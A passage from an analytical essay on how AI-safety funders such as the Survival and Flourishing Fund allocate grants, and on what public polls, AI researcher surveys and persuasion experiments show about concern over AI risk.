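The last column shows that, under averaging, Z loses all its money if A uses bigger numbers, even when A's preferences stay the same. Under turn-taking, the bigger numbers would change nothing, because the software compares A's scores only with each other. Anyone who averages the curves has to put them on a common scale first.

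SFF now uses both approaches. Besides the human evaluators, it has a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves average everyone's, weighted to give each person equal influence. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from one group of three evaluators and nothing from the synthetic mean. FAR.AI received $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the synthetic mean. MIRI therefore depended on strong support from a few people, while FAR.AI seems to have had moderate support from many. The comparison is not exact, because the amount one evaluator gives depends on what the others have already given.

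### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants in its main 2026 round. SFF divides its evaluators into three tracks. *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that SFF created the Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024 for evaluators who focus on those values, but that evaluators in every track can consider every eligible application.

| Source of recommendation | SFF's estimate | Recommended |
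|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | No separate estimate | $10.40 million |

In 2026 the Freedom Track recommended about eight times the top of its estimate, and almost half of the total. This probably doesn't mean that SFF decided to spend heavily on freedom, because the size of a track's total mostly reflects how much the donors trust its evaluators and how many good uses those evaluators can find. In 2025 the track's evaluators also recommended far more than estimated, $13.99 million against $2–4 million, but they funded all kinds of projects. Applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all sources.

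The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tends to spend more than it estimates. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds back to 2019. None came in below its estimate, and every main round since late 2022 has exceeded it. The organisers may be cautious in their estimates. But the donors set the budget after seeing the curves, so evaluators who find many good projects can also persuade them to give more. When the budget is fixed, as in most peer review, a stronger set of applications only leads to more good ones being rejected.

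The organisers of the 2026 round have also acknowledged problems with it. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, invited nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was disputed. It told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC says that this was a mistake caused by internal confusion and that the panel's opinions were never binding. According to Manifund, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, also acknowledged a backlash from some evaluators, delays, and SFC's refusal to process some grants that evaluators had recommended.

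The refusals matter more than the confusion because they weaken the appeal of the S-process, which is that one convinced evaluator can fund a project that everyone else doubts. If SFC can then refuse the grant, a controversial project needs an enthusiast and must also have no powerful opponent. SFC refuses some grants because it takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps to make, and it doesn't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It also expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more disruption.

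An evaluator in the 2026 round described further problems in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF had asked for 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. There were about 200 proposals, and this evaluator read none of them in full. Several evaluators misunderstood the curves they were drawing. One had set every applicant's marginal value to reach zero by $1.7 million, and raised some of the limits after the author objected. This is a clear case of discussion changing a vote. (A commenter who may have been that evaluator thought the limits made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.)

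SFC disputed some details. It said that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide the detailed work among themselves, and that a shorter application form would attract more careless applications. It also explained that its software records every edit, so SFC could compare the evaluators' curves before and after each meeting and measure how much discussion changes the funding allocations.

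Despite these complaints, the critic thought that SFF's grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. The critic also wanted to keep the basic idea of the S-process, because it lets people with different views each fund the projects they think are best without giving any one person lasting control of the money.

### Inflated requests and insiders

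Mowshowitz's main complaint about the incentives was that the process rewards applicants who ask for too much. In 2021, unless an evaluator changed the curve, the software assumed that the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the applicant could use. An applicant that could use only $100,000 would probably get less than it needed, because its last few thousand dollars looked almost worthless. If it could plausibly explain how it would spend $1 million, all of its first $100,000 looked valuable.

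In the example with A and B, suppose Z convinces B that it could use $200,000 instead of $100,000, and nothing else changes, including the quality of Z's work. Under turn-taking, Z's grant rises from $89,000 to $100,000, which is all the money B has. Under averaging, it rises from $54,000 to $80,000.

Evaluators can correct for this by changing the curvature, but Mowshowitz thought they did not correct enough. In 2021 SFF was planning to let them draw any curve that never rises, so they could value the first $100,000 highly and the rest at almost nothing. They would still depend on the applicant to know where the drop should come. The evaluator with the $1.7 million limits made the opposite mistake, so software that automatically discounted large requests would also be wrong.

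He also complained that insiders have an advantage. Evaluators with little time ask whether they know an applicant and whether it fits a familiar story about doing good. In 2021 most of the money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, although SFF is not part of that movement. There was also so much money that any one evaluator, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it, so an applicant mostly had to look acceptable, which is easier for someone the evaluators already know.

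Turn-taking gives outsiders some protection, since they have to convince only one evaluator. SFF has also increased the total budget for its Speculation Grants from $4 million to about $20 million. About 40 people can each make these quick grants from a personal budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. But applicants need one of these grants to be sure of a place in the main round, so those with no contacts still have to impress one of the 40 first. The 2026 advisory panel may have made this problem worse, because SFC chose its members from organisations that it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. At least three of those organisations (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received SFF recommendations in 2025, so panel members were advising on applicants who might compete with their own organisations for money.

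The rule on conflicts of interest also does less than it appears to, because it removes one interested vote but leaves the decisions to a small field of people who know one another. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was an evaluator in the Main Track in 2025. Under the 2021 rule he could not have funded MIRI, and the Main Track gave it only $46,000, but the Freedom Track recommended more than $1.5 million. The rule is meant to allow this, and a good organisation should not lose its funding because its president agreed to be an evaluator.

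### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, announced a rival version called Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It keeps most of SFF's features but aims to take much less of applicants' and evaluators' time. SFF's main round runs once a year and takes five months from the application deadline to a decision, while Lightcone Commons hopes to run a round every month. Some invited grantmakers can also commit money to a project immediately, and the next round pays them back from the first money it allocates to that project. The organisation charges donors 5%, of which 2% goes to the evaluators.

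The new system may fix the delays but do little for outsiders. Its 15 confirmed evaluators include Mowshowitz, Soares and Habryka himself, and both of SFF's 2026 donors also fund it. Manifund found that the system had published no results by 1 November 2026, about a week after its target date, although at least one applicant had announced a grant.

### Votes by a wider community

A funder can also let a larger group decide. Quadratic funding does this by counting how many people support a project as well as how much they give. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project's total should be the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

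F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, if one person gives $100, the project receives (√100)² = $100 and gets no subsidy. If 100 people give $1 each, the sum of the square roots is 100, so the project receives $10,000, of which a matching fund pays $9,900. The fund is limited, so organisers scale the subsidies down to fit. Unlike a quadratic funding subsidy, an S-process grant can come from a single enthusiast.

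The formula comes from an argument about free riding. When a project benefits everyone who contributes to it, each person weighs another dollar against only their own benefit, so ordinary donations leave the project underfunded. Under the quadratic rule, another dollar from person i raises the project's total by √F/√cᵢ dollars, so they keep giving until one more dollar in the project is worth √cᵢ/√F dollars to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all contributors, so the project gets the right amount of funding, with its last dollar producing one dollar of benefit for the group.

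The argument holds only if people act independently. A donor who splits $100 among 100 false accounts turns $100 of funding into $10,000, and real people can cheat similarly by agreeing to support each other's projects. *Public Goods Funding*, a survey of such methods, lists protection against these coalitions among the properties that a good mechanism should have. A further difficulty for AI safety is that the rule adds up benefits to contributors, while much of the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to people who have never heard of the project. Contributors may care about those people, but the formula does not ensure that they do.

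Manifund tried quadratic funding in August 2024 with a $200,000 round for projects in the effective altruism community. Participants directed part of the money, and their choices determined how a $100,000 matching fund was divided.

Donor elections are simpler. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, has held them since 2023. Users pay into a common fund, discuss the candidate charities and vote, and the most popular few share the money. Each ballot covers several candidates, so if a voter's favourite is eliminated, the vote still counts towards the others. This finds charities with broad support, but voters can't specify, as they could with an S-process curve, that a charity should get the first $10,000 and none of the next $50,000.

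The people who choose to take part in these votes have usually thought about charity far more than the general public, and many have read about AI risk for years. Neither method shows how much discussion changed the result, because the final totals don't separate people who changed their minds from those who joined late or followed the leading project. To find out, the organisers would have to record each person's choice before and after the discussion, and ideally keep some voters out of it.

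## What the public and AI researchers say should come first

Opinion polls can reach people who would never take part in a donor election, provided the pollster uses a probability sample, which means picking people at random instead of accepting volunteers. In 2026 such polls found that most Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and that AI was developing too fast. But when pollsters asked for the single most important issue, almost nobody chose AI. The same people can hold both views, and neither finding shows whether they want more spending on AI safety research.

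### Concern among the public

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed about 1,300 US adults in February and March 2026, and again in June and July. More than 1,200 took part both times. The table gives three results from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
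| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months, the only change too large to be sampling error. People's expectations of AI itself hardly moved, so growing alarm about the technology in general probably doesn't explain the rise.

Many people who like AI also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that in the first wave, 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected it to be very negative. By the summer, 63% of the people who used AI most thought so, as did 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans.

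Annenberg also asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life, covering some in each wave. People were most pessimistic about privacy, with 69% expecting harm and 6% a benefit, followed by children's safety online and jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. The list did not include human extinction or loss of control over AI, so the survey can't show how people weigh those dangers against the loss of privacy or jobs.

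A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), did ask about control. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Respondents rated the government's goals one at a time, so they could have called all of them very important, but only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

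Most voters also thought that Congress and the Trump administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Opinion varies widely outside the United States. Public First, a British research firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, and Nigerians were the most optimistic. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI takes control.

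### Polls by advocacy groups

Advocacy groups also commission polls, and they choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely US voters in June. It asked whether they agreed with three statements:

- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86% agreed).
- The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure that it is addressed (84%).
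- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control (82%).

These figures probably overstate how firmly people hold these views. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they have not thought much about, and an off switch sounds sensible for any machine. The second statement also combines two claims, so someone who doubts that the risk is serious but wants Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately.

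The institute's forced choices are more informative. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The institute says it paired most options with the strongest objection to them, but it described the standards as a way to stop AI from escaping human control or being used to make bioweapons, which few people would want to vote against.

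Support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was to allow data centres with no special rules for AI, but by 38% when the alternative included safety standards and job protections.

The sample is another reason for caution, because the institute recruited from online panels that people choose to join, and weighting can correct only for characteristics that the pollster measures. The institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg found the opposite pattern that summer, with 47% of adults under 30 expecting AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that young adults were also the most likely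 to see AI as very risky for society in the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025.

The surveys asked different questions, which may explain part of the contradiction. But a campaign would focus on persuading young people if it relied on the institute's survey, and older people if it relied on Annenberg's.

### Why so few people put AI first

The low figures for AI come from questions that allow only one or two answers. In an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote, which put it joint 19th. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. Both figures appear in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. In a July poll by the news outlet Puck (2026), voters chose a first and a second issue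 from a list of 16. Only 2% put AI first and another 2% put it second, while 45% chose the cost of living as one of their two.

| Poll | What respondents had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree that powerful AI needs an off switch | 86% agreed |
| AP-NORC | Rate the importance of keeping AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
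| Public First | Rank their top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third included AI |
| Puck | Pick the two most important issues from a list | 4% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Pick the country's most important problem | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena | Name the most important issue for their vote, with no list | Under 0.5% |

A voter might rate the cost of living 10 out of 10 for importance, health care 9 and AI 8. This voter would tell a pollster that AI is very important, and would include it in a list of the top three issues but not the top two. If every voter felt this way, one poll would find that 100% thought AI very important, while another would find that nobody named it as one of the top two issues.

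People are even less likely to name AI when a question offers no list of issues, because they have to think of it themselves. Researchers then sort the answers into categories, and they will probably count "jobs" as the economy whether the voter was thinking of a factory that moved abroad or a chatbot that does their work. Hashim and colleagues argue that worry about AI feeds into wider concerns about jobs, electricity bills and corruption. If so, the lowest figures underestimate the influence of that worry, but the totals don't show by how much.

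The wording of a question can change the result for any issue. In Reuters/Ipsos (2026), a poll from 21–24 August, 22% of registered voters chose the economy, unemployment and jobs as the country's most important problem. The following week, 47% said that the cost of living would be the single most important factor in their vote, according to Ipsos' *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026). The figures differ because the second question was about voting and the published answers to the first had no separate category for the cost of living. Those answers had no category for AI either, so the 3% in October can't be compared with an August figure.

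AI's exact rank means very little. The pollster David Shor placed it 22nd among voters' issues in September, roughly level with crime. In the August poll, crime, education and the environment each got 2%, and with about 1,200 respondents, sampling error could easily reorder issues that close together. A low rank also doesn't mean that people want little spent on an issue, as education's 2% isn't evidence that Americans want to defund schools.

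Voters who did care about AI also had trouble finding a party to vote for. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked adults which party they trusted to handle each of 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither, the highest "neither" share of any issue. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. After the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

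### Money for safety research

None of these polls included a question about whether the government should spend more on AI safety research. The closest question was in the Wisconsin survey, where Eom and colleagues report that 46.5% supported "federal funding for research that involves artificial intelligence" and 32.2% opposed it. But this covers all AI research, so someone who fears more capable systems might oppose the funding and still want money for safety.

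More people supported AI research (61%) than supported paying for it with federal money. Support for federal funding seems to depend more on attitudes to science than on fear of AI. Among respondents with the most confidence in science as an institution, 62% supported federal funding, compared with 32% of those with the least. The two groups had similar views of the danger, with 48% of the most confident and 53% of the least confident thinking AI very risky for society. Making people more worried about AI may therefore do little to increase support for research, at least among people who distrust the scientists who would do it.

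Other polls cover topics close to safety funding. About two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported authorising a federal office to test AI, but the institute's summary gives no budget for it. In October, the Economist/YouGov (2026) poll asked registered voters whether AI was advancing too fast and whether to regulate it more. It also covered government spending on defence, veterans, education, the environment and foreign aid, but not on AI.

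Some polls do include a trade-off, but over speed instead of money. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites one in which 60% wanted the US to slow AI development for the sake of safety "even if that means China gets ahead of us". This is better evidence of commitment than agreement with an off switch, because the question includes a serious downside. But it doesn't show that these people want to pay for research, since they might prefer a law that makes companies test their own products.

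A better question would state what the government spends now and where the extra money would come from. For example, a pollster could say that Congress has allowed the federal AI centre up to $10 million for the year, then ask whether to raise this to $100 million by taking $90 million from other AI research. Half the respondents could see a version that takes the money from cancer research instead. If support fell sharply in the second version, support in the first would mostly reflect a low opinion of other AI research.

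### What AI researchers worry about

Surveys of AI researchers have the same problems as polls of the public, and it is much harder to get a representative sample. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe what they believe is the largest such survey so far. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those with recent AI papers on a preprint site. They sent reminders but offered no payment. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started, but the results come from only about 4.3% of those invited.

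Survey respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Researchers sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, came to 3.4%.

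O'Donovan and colleagues treat the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's focus on what they call long-term, speculative risks. But the figure depends heavily on how they drew the categories. They counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The five categories add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fall into several of them. That is more than malicious use, the largest single category. Combining categories also supports the paper's argument, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse. The survey is good evidence that researchers have no single dominant worry, but weaker evidence that few of them worry about losing control of AI.

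The low response rate probably matters less for this question than it seems to. If the researchers who worry most about extinction were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true figure for existential risk would be about 7% instead of 3.4%, still a small minority. The survey's date is a bigger problem. Researchers answered in mid-2024 and may have changed their minds since, as the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development in September 2026.

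Their main worries also varied with what they expected AI to become. About half (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks, was inevitable. Of this group, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. The second group was more likely to name hype as their main worry (10% against 2%). Much of the disagreement over priorities may therefore come from different forecasts about AI.

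The survey's respondents wanted more government money for AI in health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. The funding question was about areas where AI is used, so the answers do not show whether researchers would move money from capabilities to safety. A majority also thought that the technology industry played too big a role in setting research priorities.

### Researchers on safety research

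AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers on whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. Just under half of respondents wanted more priority for it in 2016, compared with 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. ChatGPT can't explain the rise to 69%, because the 2022 survey took place a few months before its release. The share barely changed afterwards.

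The answers are relative to what the field received at the time. Someone who wanted more in 2016 could think today's far larger budgets are enough. Like most polls of the public, the question also omits what would get less.

The 2023 survey is better known for asking 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. But they argue that policymakers should concentrate on present harms, so neither group is neutral about which risks a survey should ask about.

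The two surveys conflict less than this dispute suggests. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, want much more safety research and still write "misinformation" when asked for one worry, because misinformation is already happening. The 70% who wanted more safety research were also not necessarily worried about extinction, since such research can include work on bias or misuse.

### Where researchers and the public differ

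The clearest disagreement is about benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

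The two groups agreed much more about harms than about benefits. Both ranked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime in their top three from the same list. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was people spending less time with each other. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those who worked in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest, so nationality probably doesn't explain the gap over benefits.

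Other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues review support this picture. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Pew found that AI experts were more optimistic than the public but that both groups wanted more regulation. When members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had to choose a priority, 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly.

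Survey figures on extinction can't be compared directly, although they suggest a much bigger gap. Hashim and colleagues cite a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", while only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The public was rating one danger, whereas the researchers had to choose among all dangers. The public's figure would presumably fall a long way if pollsters asked for a single greatest worry, and most researchers might well call a 5% chance of extinction a "moderate" risk. Measuring the gap would require asking both groups the same question in the same year.

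The choice of experts also matters. O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI and engineers who apply it in other fields, and 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. AI Impacts recruited people who had published in leading machine learning conferences and journals. A survey of staff at the largest AI companies might give different results. In the 2024 survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to worry about hype and jobs. Few people in any of these groups specialise in AI safety, and knowing how to train a model is not enough to judge how much good another million dollars of safety research would do.

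Researchers are therefore a poor stand-in for a well-informed public. They know far more about AI than most people, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn their living from it. Their optimism could come from their knowledge or from their choice of career. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, found that members of the public who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more worried about particular risks. Their knowledge may not be what makes them optimistic either, since people who like a technology are more likely to learn about it.

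## Whether hearing the arguments changes minds

Researchers can test whether hearing the arguments changes people's views on AI by polling the same people before and after or, better, by choosing at random who hears them. Studies of both kinds suggest that people who hear a case for AI risk usually become somewhat more worried straight away, and that some also become more supportive of government action. There is little evidence that the change lasts, that people come to rank AI higher among their priorities, or that they act on their concern.

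### The Harvard event

The Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held on 11 March 2026, began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments Kestin had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals, because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

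About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming AI companies carry on "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven probability ranges.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
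| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their risk estimate | 17% | 28% |

Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same risk estimate both times, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered it. The mean estimate rose by 6.4 percentage points. The mean is a better summary than the median, which exaggerates the change because it can only move by a whole range at a time.

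The increase from 93% to 96% on the priority question amounts to two people. With 93% already agreeing, the question could not have shown a large increase in agreement whatever Soares said, but the number who agreed strongly rose by eleven.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
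|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had similar estimates before the talk, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with everyone else. Most likely, people who already knew the arguments had taken them into account. But people rated their own familiarity only after the event. Those who were impressed by new arguments may have realised how little they had known and rated their familiarity lower, which would produce some of the same pattern.

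The result for experts is weaker than it looks, since the 20% who lowered their estimates were only two people. None of the ten raised their estimates, which is more striking, but this would still happen about one time in twelve if each expert were as likely to raise theirs as the people who knew "a great deal".

### Learning and other explanations

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise in risk estimates. This means the pattern in the 35 changed answers was 3,734 times as likely if each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up, the figure that fits the results best, as it was if each was equally likely to go up or down. Equal chances are therefore a very poor explanation, but the ratio cannot distinguish learning from anything else that would push answers up.

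Social pressure is one such influence. The audience had just spent an hour with Soares, who argues that AI could kill everyone and was one of the two people running the survey. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to agree with him but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, do not remove it. The survey also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and if those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the matched answers exaggerate the talk's effect.

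The audience had also chosen to come, and it was unusual even for Harvard. When polled in 2023, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement about global priorities, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

The priority statement puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* warns that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, either because people care a lot about the other threats or because they don't find the comparison credible. So someone can be very worried about AI and still disagree with the statement. Agreeing also didn't require giving anything up, so the poll provides no evidence about how the audience would divide a research budget.

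### Votes at debates

The best-known two-sided debate on AI risk took place in Canada on 22 June 2023, when the Munk Debates series put forward the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against.

The organisers' results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), shows that audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, which gave the opponents the win. However, von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers had to collect votes by email. They first announced 61% for the motion and later corrected it to 64%.

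In a notice, Munk Debates (2023) concluded that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but this was the net change, not the number of people who changed. Each of the following would turn 67% into 64% in an audience of 1,000.

| What happened | Switched to "no" | Switched to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Few people changed their minds | 30 | 0 |
| Most people changed their minds | 330 | 300 |
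| Nobody did, but 50% of opponents and only 44% of supporters answered the email | 0 | 0 |

Careless voting also reduces measured support for whichever side starts ahead. If a tenth of the audience had answered at random in the second vote, support would have fallen from 67% to about 65% without anyone learning anything. That drop is over half of the swing that decided the debate.

Even an accurate count of the people who switched would be a poor measure of learning. Someone who arrives thinking extinction is 90% likely and leaves thinking it is 15% likely has learned a lot, but may still consider AI an existential threat and vote the same way. Someone who was almost undecided may switch because a speaker was funny. At the start, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds, but the result doesn't show how many did.

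Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, thought their opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, did well by using familiar ideas, for example that people have always feared new technology. One reader who replied had the opposite bias and thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, but still moved towards Bengio's position, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the reader already knew and agreed with. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the Harvard result, where people who had heard the arguments before moved less.

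Different audiences can also reach opposite verdicts on the same debate. VICE's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* describes an earlier debate in which 59% of the people in the hall ended up voting for a motion sceptical of AI. Only 40% of online viewers did, although that was just 57 votes.

The Harvard and Munk events differed in their audiences, their questions and the state of AI at the time, and Kestin did raise counterarguments. Their results therefore don't establish that the case for extinction risk persuades people only when nobody argues back. To test whether opposition makes a difference, an organiser would need to randomly assign similar people to a talk with or without opponents.

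### Experiments on how people see the risk

A randomised experiment assigns messages to people by chance, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the messages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

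In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

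The experiments mainly tested whether stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, as critics often argue. There was no consistent sign that they do. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which gives the critics some support. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the drop. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

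Separate ratings are a weak test of distraction, though, because respondents can raise one rating without lowering another, while legislators have limited time and research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas and funding.

Longer texts can also change people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference. They also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. After reading these, people took a much less positive view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if readers'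 views had changed than if they had not.

The same readers became less confident that testing can make AI safe. This could raise support for research among people who want better tests and lower it among people who decide that testing is a waste of money. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about both subjects before and after the reading, so some of the fall in confidence may come from the change in questions. They asked the same question about society both times. They had no control group, but chance or repetition seems unlikely to have caused so clear a change in the answers to that question.

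Brief descriptions of AI's dangers may not be enough to change minds. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports a study by the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans read about 16 possible dangers, one at a time. Their general concern about AI was no higher at the end. Most had probably already heard of deepfakes, scams and job losses, so the result also fits the idea that new arguments have the most effect.

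### Support for government action

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment on policy views with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They showed some participants a fictitious politician's statement about AI, automation and the economy. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

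The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each group and people who saw no statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

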